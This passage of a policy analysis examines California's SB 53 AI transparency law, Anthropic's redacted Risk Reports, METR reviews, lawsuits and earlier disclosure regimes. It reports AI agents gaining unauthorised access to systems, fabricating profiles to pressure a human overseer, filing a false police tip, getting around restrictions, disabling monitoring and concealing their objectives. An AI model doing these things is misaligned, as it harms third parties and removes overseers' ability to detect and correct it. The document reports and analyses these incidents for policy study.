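The reports' main weakness is that Anthropic can stop publishing them without breaking SB 53. It could do this by revising its voluntary policy, as it did to drop its pause commitment.

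### Redactions and outside reviewers

Anthropic's reasons for redacting its Risk Reports resemble the grounds SB 53 allows for redacting required documents. But Anthropic says in its policy that its list of reasons is not exhaustive, and the list includes "other confidential business information", which is broader than trade secrets. Anthropic can therefore redact more from a voluntary report than it could from a required one under the act. It does promise to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly.

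Readers usually can't tell how much a redaction matters. In February, Anthropic removed an entire appendix, which the contents page lists only as "[Appendix redacted]". In August, it removed its whole account of one incident.

Some information about that incident came from a review that a Claude model wrote and Anthropic published. Anthropic had given the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft section on misalignment omitted or over-redacted anything. The review, which the model produced in 24 minutes, ranked the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment and argued that Anthropic could have described it in abstract terms.

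According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair but did not restore the redacted incident. A company's own model is no substitute for an independent reviewer, but readers would have known less about the redaction without the model's review.

Anthropic requires itself to commission a full outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but had not done so by August.

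METR has reviewed parts of the reports anyway. For the February report's section on automated research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to make certain revisions to the public report. If Anthropic made them, readers without access to the redacted passages would still benefit from the review.

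METR's access to the August report varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact that information from the review, but METR could reveal whether it had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

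An independent organisation with access to confidential evidence therefore disagreed publicly with Anthropic on an important point. California's confidential system does not provide for such public disagreement. But METR published this review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report describes, and companies had released several new models by then.

### How incidents became public

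A company can only disclose an incident it has noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment that let the models reach the internet.

A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, gives a timeline of the incidents. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic did not notice it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and published its findings a week later. Nearly all the delay therefore came before Anthropic knew about the incidents.

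SB 53's 15-day deadline would not have helped, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

The public learned of the next incident from a government tester, without having to rely on the developer. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes how an agent created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing a software project.

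OpenAI published more cases, and by 16 October it had described 19 in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Readers therefore learned of many of them several months late, though OpenAI may not have noticed them right away. Governments did not always hear promptly either. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

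Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, shows more directly how companies can tell governments more than the public. It describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but left all the organisations' names and some details out of the report. It said it did this at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

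Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than those it had reported earlier. One agency soon became known anyway, when Fortune reported that in July a Claude model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Most of these incidents probably fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the public can't tell whether either company reported any of them to California.

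### Should this information stay confidential?

One argument for confidentiality is that companies may look less hard for weaknesses in their internal controls if they have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues share this concern and suggest that developers would be less averse to outside reviews if the reviewers agreed to keep them private.

Security is another reason, because even a misaligned model could use a detailed description of a company's monitoring to evade it. Before SB 53 took effect, companies were considering how to report without revealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Puzzle Over California AI Safety Rules* (2025). If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might speed up their own research.

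On the other hand, a confidential report doesn't warn other companies. Anthropic started looking for its own incidents two days after OpenAI published one. If OpenAI had told only California, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them. Anthropic says it disclosed the problem with its contractor platforms partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. Other developers get such warnings only if the company publishes them or a regulator passes them on quickly.

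Confidentiality also means that only a few officials can check what companies report. These officials may know less about AI than the researchers who would have read a public report. Without seeing the information, voters cannot judge how well the officials respond to it.

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for technical details, such as how a filter works or which flaw a model exploited. They are much weaker for basic facts, such as whether a company uses a stronger model than any it has released, or how many failures it found last quarter. Disclosing even these facts could encourage competitors to move faster, but Anthropic evidently thought it could reveal Model 2's existence and approximate abilities. California could require similar disclosures without publishing the confidential summaries.

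### A proposal for reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions that companies should answer about internal deployments, covering the models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Their definition of internal deployment includes models that are also on sale, if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or maintaining its core systems. A definition limited to unreleased models would exclude a public model that was helping to train its successor.

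They would start with four questions that they think would be useful to outsiders at little cost or risk to companies:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

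The last question is the most revealing because its answer is a proportion that readers can follow over time. If that proportion fell, people would be checking less of the work that produces the next model.

The paper favours a separate report over a section in a system card, because a company keeps using its models internally between releases. A company would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. This schedule is more frequent than Anthropic's. To limit the work, a company could mostly reaffirm its previous report if little had changed.

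Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish a high-level version and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest basing the public version on the confidential summaries that companies already have to prepare for California, with redactions. They did not estimate the total cost, but expect most of it to come from setting up the first report.

The proposal from Charnock and colleagues does less to establish whether the answers are true. They acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside could check, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because their published frameworks create a written record. That record helps only if someone later finds evidence that contradicts it, which is unlikely for a model that outsiders never use.

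Giving evaluators access is a more convincing safeguard. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first risk assessment to cover several companies' internal use of AI. SB 53 did not require them to give this access.

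## Do legal risks change what companies and executives say elsewhere?

AI companies also discuss catastrophic risk in interviews, blog posts, testimony and investor filings, where SB 53 doesn't tell them what to cover. The law hasn't stopped their executives from warning of severe dangers. They kept doing so in 2026, even though people suing the companies were quoting such warnings in court. Nobody has measured whether executives talk about these dangers more or less often than before the law.

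### Which laws cover which statements?

SB 53 bars a developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A company could violate the ban by falsely claiming in a blog post that it tests dangerous models in sealed environments. The ban normally doesn't cover a chief executive's estimate of the chance that AI in general will end in disaster, because the estimate isn't about the company's own models and nobody could prove it false. The ban also applies to developers, not individuals, so a court might have to decide whether an executive was speaking for the company.

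On a plain reading, the ban covers testimony to legislators. But the constitutional right to petition the government could make it hard for the state to sue over what a company says while lobbying.

Consumer-protection laws cover more subjects, since they apply to any claim that could mislead customers, such as an advertisement that exaggerates a chatbot's accuracy. Securities law protects investors and is strictest for a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. The company must describe the main risks to the investment. If it leaves out something important, shareholders who lose money can sue, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

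Securities law therefore gives companies a reason to warn more, since a company loses little by listing a danger that never arises but may owe its shareholders a great deal if it omits one that does. A company can usually avoid violating SB 53's ban by saying nothing, except in the documents the act requires.

### Companies' own words as evidence

Plaintiffs in at least five lawsuits have relied on what AI companies said publicly about safety or risk.

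| Lawsuit | Statements relied on | Legal claims they support |
|---|---|---|
| Tamlyn Hunt against OpenAI (Hawaii, 2025) | Warnings by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; safety promises OpenAI dropped | Failure to warn, negligent design, defective product, public nuisance |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman (June 2026) | Claims that ChatGPT is safe and reliable | Deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation |
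| AI users against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google (2026) | Public support for slowing AI development together | Illegal restraint of competition |
| Public Citizen and others against five developers (November 2026) | Executives' warnings of catastrophe; Anthropic's prospectus | Unfair competition |
| California against OpenAI (November 2026) | Assurances about monitoring and sandboxes; warnings about AI cyberattacks | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

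In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier objects to OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". He contrasts these reassurances with a study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45 per cent of their answers about world events. He also complains that OpenAI's advertisements, including one about running a 2,000-acre farm, do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* reports four claims of deceptive and unfair trade practices and one of fraudulent misrepresentation, along with claims of negligence, product liability and nuisance.

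Most of the harms Uthmeier describes, such as suicides and children's dependence on the chatbot, fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid such a suit would tone down its advertising, but it would have no reason to stop warning about extreme risks and might add warnings.

The nonprofits' case depends much more on companies' warnings. Public Citizen and three other groups want a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups write that the companies "have been frank about where this leaves us as a society". They quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".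 They also cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call five practices unlawful, including deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks and developing AI that improves itself. The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they don't establish that developing AI breaks any law. Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law must also show that they lost money or property.

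Some of the quotations also lack context. The groups write that Altman "announced" in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Tamlyn Hunt, who used the same remark in the Hawaii suit, concedes that Altman was probably joking. Amodei's estimate was about the future of AI as a whole, not Anthropic's models.

Most of the warnings date from before 2026, and Musk's goes back to 2014. An executive who stopped giving warnings now would still have the old ones quoted in court, so silence would offer little protection. But new warnings do add to the evidence. The groups also cite an amended prospectus that Anthropic had filed only two days before they sued.

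Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, brought the Hawaii suit as a private citizen and describes it in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He sued before SB 53 took effect, asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures it had itself called for. Besides Altman's remark, he relies on a 2023 statement that Altman signed about the risk of extinction from AI, and on OpenAI's abandoned promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president.

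One of Hunt's claims is that OpenAI failed to warn people adequately about its products. The suit also quotes Altman's warnings, but those were about the end of the world, while Hunt's complaint is about misinformation and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. An executive's public warning can prove that the company knew its technology was dangerous without telling customers what they need to know about the product.

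In its suit against OpenAI, California cites the company's own reassurances, warnings and admissions. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly promising robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The office also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which supports its argument that the company could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face.

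Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta cites a later OpenAI research report too, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer could see this use of OpenAI's own disclosures as a good reason to publish less about failures.

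OpenAI may already be guarded with investigators. The Attorney General's Office says the company answered its subpoenas with a little public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but by mid-October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two counts may use different definitions, but the public learned the larger number only because the state sued. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had been "extensive and transparent" in its response to the incident and had engaged constructively with the office.

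Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for penalties instead, which may explain his choice of law.

A public call for restraint can lead to a lawsuit. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California accused four developers of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. The case will presumably depend on whether that agreement was more than a shared public position.

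These suits give companies different incentives about what to say. Florida's suit discourages boasting, the nonprofits' suit discourages warnings, and Hunt's encourages clearer warnings about products. A lawsuit can also prompt a company to say more. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, says OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had further safeguards. The public might not otherwise have heard about the pause.

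### What Anthropic told investors

Like SB 53, securities law makes AI companies write about risk. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, before the largest public offering on record. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the prospectus's section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words. The same section in Meta's IPO prospectus had 15,600.

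SpaceX, whose AI division includes the former xAI, has also filed a prospectus. Risk factors took up 38 of its more than 250 pages (at most 15 per cent), compared with 93 of Anthropic's 335 pages (28 per cent), according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic was franker about catastrophe, because SpaceX also had to cover rockets and satellites, and Anthropic used many of its pages for ordinary business risks and its dispute with the Pentagon.

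The passages on extreme risk are still striking for a prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says people hold this concern even "within our organization". It also wrote that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. It disclosed that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

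Some of this overlaps with what SB 53 keeps confidential. Anthropic told investors that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. It warned that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. Securities law led the company to describe this danger publicly, but only in general terms.

In the passage on misuse that Nolan quotes from the prospectus, Anthropic writes only that risks in biology "could result in even greater harm" than cyberattacks. Its safety documents are more specific about subjects such as biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic explained why it kept stricter safeguards. In its August Risk Report, it gave a level of risk and admitted to the missing filters on its contractor platforms.

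Amodei's statements have been more alarming than either kind of document. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to take over the whole internet in as little as six to 12 months. The passages that Nolan and Ortutay quote from the prospectus give no probability or date for a catastrophe.

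Anthropic's statements may be consistent, since a company can believe that today's models pose a low risk and that later ones could be disastrous. But an investor who read only the prospectus would not learn how likely Anthropic's chief executive thinks such a disaster is.

Commentators disagree about how frank the filing was. Mills called its risk factors some of the most extreme in the history of public offerings. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. Both judgements are reasonable, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' filings, and Mowshowitz knew what Anthropic says elsewhere.

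Before Anthropic's filing appeared, the website The State of AI predicted that the company would describe catastrophic risk as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The prediction was partly right. Anthropic wrote, for instance, that developing models faster than safety measures could lead to "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". But it also mentioned the danger to humanity directly, which it probably would not have done if its lawyers had cared only about sounding respectable.

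Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus for people who aren't investors. SB 53's transparency reports already serve part of this purpose, but the act's penalty clause gives members of the public no right to sue if a company leaves out something important, which puts them in a much weaker position than shareholders.

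Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it will have to update its risk factors in annual reports. Readers can then compare the wording from year to year to see whether the warnings become more specific or become boilerplate.

### Are executives saying more or less about extreme risk?

No study has isolated the effect of SB 53 or any other disclosure law on what AI executives say in public. The closest systematic evidence is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which includes an indicator of how openly companies discuss extreme risks. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It also criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying the risks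 of frontier AI.

These are judgements about whether companies' words match their actions, so they don't show whether executives now mention extreme risk more often. The institute also stopped collecting evidence in June, before the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's listing.

A useful study would collect every speech, interview and piece of testimony the same executives have given since about 2024, and separate remarks about their own models from remarks about AI in general. Counting only the warnings that made headlines would be misleading, because journalists ask more questions about risk after an incident. Even with a careful count, it would be hard to separate the effect of SB 53 from the effects of everything else that happened in 2026.

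Some executives have kept discussing severe risks after a law began penalising misleading statements about them, which is enough to reject the simplest version of the silence hypothesis, that they would stop. Amodei warned about a swarm of agents more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August.

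A narrower hypothesis is more plausible. Companies may speak freely about the dangers of AI in general but become careful about their own failures and obligations. The calls for a pause fit this hypothesis. The pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause or end it. Mowshowitz likewise interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down on its own. A promise with so many conditions would be very hard to break, which would reduce the company's legal risk if its words were used in court.

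But commercial pressure could also explain the conditions. Anthropic says it cannot bear the cost of slowing down alone, which would give it a reason to attach conditions even without SB 53. OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring is also evidence against the narrower hypothesis, because it was a specific and embarrassing admission about OpenAI's own models.

Several things besides the law could have encouraged companies to speak openly. Their models became much more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in almost every major operating system and browser. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could not have kept quiet for long, because the victim already knew. Anthropic had to write about risk in order to sell shares. The State of AI also observes that "doom talk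 has been good for Anthropic", which was warning about catastrophe long before SB 53.

Lobbying is another possible motive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. They asked for more government investment and collaboration to protect infrastructure such as hospitals and water systems. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*, Public Citizen accused them of fighting to weaken or block critical safeguards at the same time. A company can use a warning like this to help it ask for public money without disclosing whether its own safeguards work.

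## What happened when other disclosures became mandatory?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and covers only a handful of companies, so a change of management at one company can be mistaken for an effect of the law. Older disclosure rules have longer records, some covering thousands of companies. These records suggest that a duty to publish makes reluctant companies write much more and rarely makes companies in general go quiet. But much of the new text soon becomes boilerplate.

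### Risk factors in annual reports

The closest match to SB 53 is a 2005 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the US. It requires most listed companies to describe their main risks in a "risk factors" section of their annual reports. As with SB 53, many companies already published this kind of information, and the regulator let them decide which risks to write about. The SEC told them to avoid boilerplate but gave them no template.

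Before 2005, companies published risk factors partly because of a 1995 law that protects them from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied the forecasts. Companies that shareholders were likely to sue therefore had much more reason than others to publish warnings.

In *Carrot or Stick?*, Nelson and Pritchard (2014) used this difference to study the 2005 rule. They estimated each company's risk of a shareholder lawsuit, chose 181 high-risk and 112 low-risk companies, and followed their annual reports from 1996 to 2010. The lengths in the table are medians.

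| Risk factors section | High risk of a lawsuit | Low risk of a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Length before the rule | 265 words in 1996, then a steady rise | Never more than 600 words |
| Length after the rule | 6,602 words by 2010 | A sharp rise, but usually less than half as long as the other group's |
| Length relative to management's discussion of results, before the rule | About 50 per cent from 2000 | About 10 per cent |
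| The same, after the rule | About 50 per cent | About 50 per cent |
| Readability after the rule | Possibly a little worse | Much better |

The rule very probably caused the change among the low-risk companies. They had written about the same amount for nine years and then wrote far more as soon as the SEC required it. System cards show a similar pattern so far, with Google's and Meta's changing much more than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

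Nelson and Pritchard also measured how much companies copied from the previous year. They split each section into overlapping sequences of three words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in two documents, then:

resemblance = (sequences in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (sequences in either *A* or *B*)

For example, "the model may cause harm" and "the model may cause damage" each contain three three-word sequences. They share two of the four distinct sequences, so their resemblance is 0.5. The median score between a company's risk factors in consecutive years was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones. Sections by two different companies scored about 0.02 on average, so companies were reusing their own text.

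When the rule took effect, the score for low-risk companies dropped sharply because they had to write new material. It quickly returned to its old level because they wrote a proper section once and then went back to copying.

For SB 53, 2026 corresponds to that first year. A company that rewrote its framework for the law may change it little in later years, and a study that ended in December 2026 would miss this. System cards should be harder to reuse from one release to the next, because each new model needs new test results, though a company can still repeat the passages that interpret those results.

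### Did investors learn anything?

To find out whether risk factors were informative, Nelson and Pritchard checked whether unusually long sections predicted riskier shares over the following year. Before the rule, long sections predicted shares that swung more and moved more sharply with the market, but only for companies with a high risk of a lawsuit.

After the rule, longer sections predicted larger swings in share price in both groups, but they did not predict how sharply the shares moved with the market in either group. Nelson and Pritchard no longer found a statistical difference between the groups. The reluctant companies' warnings had become more useful. The other companies' warnings may have become somewhat less useful, as critics of mandatory disclosure would expect.

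*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) was more positive. It studied the first years of the rule, from 2005 to 2008, and found that riskier companies wrote more. Companies also gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. For example, a company with heavy debts wrote more about its finances. It is therefore unlikely that every company pasted in the same list.

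In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. Over that period, the median report roughly doubled in length, from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. New rules explained most of the growth, and three topics, including risk factors, accounted for almost all of it. The reports also became more repetitive and harder to read, with more boilerplate and fewer specific details.

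These findings are compatible. An investor can learn something from a company writing ten pages about its debts, even if all the wording is standard. The study by Dyer and colleagues had no comparison group of companies exempt from the new rules, so it can't show that the rules caused all of the decline in quality. But the topics regulators had made compulsory accounted for much of it.

The more encouraging results are less relevant to catastrophic AI risk. Share prices move every day, so researchers could compare hundreds of companies' warnings with what happened next. An AI catastrophe may happen once or never, and neither outcome would show which company had described its risk accurately. Five companies are also too few for the length of their reports to serve as a statistical signal, especially when there is no agreed way to measure the risk.

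Risk factors also deal with what could go wrong, so a company can say that it might suffer a cyberattack without having tested anything. SB 53 requires companies to summarise the results of assessments they have carried out. Those summaries should be harder to fill with standard warnings.

### Did companies go quiet?

When the SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in 2000, critics feared that it would make companies say less, the same fear now raised about AI disclosure rules. Until then, executives could hint at future profits to favoured analysts before telling anyone else. The regulation required them to tell everyone or no one. A company could therefore comply by saying nothing, so the regulation is a good test of whether companies choose to do that.

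*Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment* (Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang, 2003) found that companies made considerably more voluntary public statements about future earnings after Regulation FD than before it. *Private Earnings Guidance and Its Implications for Disclosure Regulation* (Wang, 2007) looked at companies that appeared to have been guiding analysts in private, and found that some began giving that guidance publicly while others stopped giving it. Companies with more to lose from informing competitors were more likely to stop.

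Average disclosure can therefore rise while the companies with the most sensitive information say less. In AI, those may be the companies whose internal models are furthest ahead. Executives who kept quiet about earnings also knew that their company would publish the true figure in its results within weeks. Nothing similar forces an AI company to reveal its private assessment.

The risk-factor rule offers further evidence that mandatory disclosure need not silence companies. HKUST (2022) describes a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that compared companies that had published risk factors voluntarily with "late disclosers" that began only when the rule required it. After the rule, the late disclosers issued more forward-looking statements, which remained voluntary. The researchers attributed the increase to managers seeing less risk of being sued over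 such statements.

That explanation probably depends on the 1995 law, which protected forecasts accompanied by warnings. Companies that had to publish their risk factors already had the warnings they needed. SB 53 has no similar protection for forecasts, only a good-faith exception. Frank warnings in a system card do not protect a company if an executive later makes a careless statement about its safeguards. Legislators who wanted companies to speak more freely could copy the 1995 law and protect reasonable forecasts by companies that publish detailed assessments.

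### Reports of cyberattacks

In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule resembles SB 53's incident reporting requirement, except that the public can read the filings. Because each company decides for itself what is material, it could try to avoid reporting an incident by judging it immaterial.

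In the first months after the SEC's cyberattack disclosure rule took effect in December 2023, some companies used the heading meant for material incidents to report attacks they had not found to be material. Microsoft, for example, filed a report under that heading in January 2024 while stating that the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. So many companies did this that in May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporate finance division, asked them to keep that heading for incidents they had found to be material and to report others under a heading for voluntary disclosures.

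Companies filed the reports, but often with little detail. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed filings from roughly the first year and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. This is partly unavoidable with a four-day deadline, because a company may still be working out what the attackers took. Cautious lawyers had also apparently decided to err on the side of filing, but to include as little as possible in each report.

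Cyberattacks are common enough that lawyers have developed routine ways of handling them. Outsiders such as customers, police or the attackers often know about an attack, so a company that hides one may be found out. Many AI incidents happen inside a company with no outside witness, so a company that stays silent is less likely to be found out. The SEC rule on cyberattacks is a better guide to how companies would write public incident reports than to whether they would file confidential ones.

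### Statements about forced labour

Companies can comply with the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, which took effect in 2012, by publishing very little. The act applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in California and have worldwide sales above $100 million. They must say on their websites to what extent, if any, they take five steps to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains, such as auditing suppliers and training staff.

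Because of the words "if any," a company that does none of the five can comply by saying so. SB 53 treats the use of outside evaluators the same way. The supply-chain act also has weak enforcement. The Attorney General can ask a court to order a company to publish its statement, but the act itself provides no fine.

*Mandated Social Disclosure* (Birkey, Guidry and colleagues, 2018) examined 105 retailers. Most had published a statement, but the paper concluded that these were more symbolic than substantive. Companies with greater supply-chain risks did say more. The law therefore produced statements but gave readers little they could use to check what happened in factories.

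This is probably the best warning of how SB 53 could fail. A retailer knows little about suppliers several steps away and has an incentive not to find out, much as an AI company has an incentive not to test a model. California has since given itself stronger tools for AI, including SB 53's fines, and AI companies know much more about their own models than a retailer knows about a distant cotton farm. But journalists can't inspect an unreleased model the way they can visit a factory.

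### Mine safety, where conduct changed

The strongest evidence that a disclosure rule can change conduct comes from mining. Since 2010, US law has required listed companies that own mines to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records include information such as citations from federal inspectors for violations. Most of this information was already on a government website, so the law mainly changed where it appeared.

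*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by companies that file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. After disclosure became mandatory, citations at the first group fell by 11 per cent relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13 per cent. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9 per cent, which suggests that some of the improvement came from working more slowly or carefully.

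Mine operators report injuries themselves, so less complete reporting could explain part of that decline. Operators have much less control over citations, which inspectors write. Christensen and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that investors became more aware of safety once the records appeared in documents they already read.

The mining case is more convincing than the others because the researchers had a comparison group and an outside measure that existed before the law. Catastrophic AI risk has neither, and no inspector visits AI companies to count violations. Mines also have accidents every month, so their owners quickly learn whether a safety measure works. A citation means much the same thing at one mine as at another, whereas two AI companies' results on biological risk may come from different tests of models that will both be obsolete within months.

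The federal inspectors were responsible for much of what was credited to the mining disclosure law. Bommasani and colleagues, the experts who advised Governor Newsom, drew a similar lesson from case studies of consumer products and energy, where they saw an advantage in combining the industry's expertise with independent checks on its safety claims. If Illinois's auditors begin producing findings in 2028 that readers can compare across companies, the mining evidence will become more relevant to AI.

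### Training data, a law from the same day

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. Some of the same companies are covered by both laws, so their AB 2013 summaries show what they write when they have much less reason to be open.

California's AB 2013 lists 12 disclosure topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). These include where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The law covers releases since the start of 2022 and, unlike most of SB 53, applies to developers of any size. It has no penalty of its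 own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through the unfair competition law.

The published summaries are general. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad categories: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which software generates. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI likewise names broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

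An illustrator checking whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on a particular drawing might find a source and a range of dates to investigate, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. OpenAI's summary covers its systems together, so a reader would also struggle to learn how the training data differed between models. OpenAI's list is a fair example of boilerplate because most developers of large language models could truthfully publish something close to it.

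*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both working to comply. Companies can evidently comply without disclosing much detail.

OpenAI's system cards are far more informative than its training-data summary, although both laws require summaries and leave the level of detail open. The difference must come mainly from the company's other incentives. It already had reasons to publish system cards, but details of its training data could help competitors and the writers and artists who want to sue. When a law is vague about detail, companies seem to publish detailed documents only if they already wanted to.

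### xAI's lawsuit

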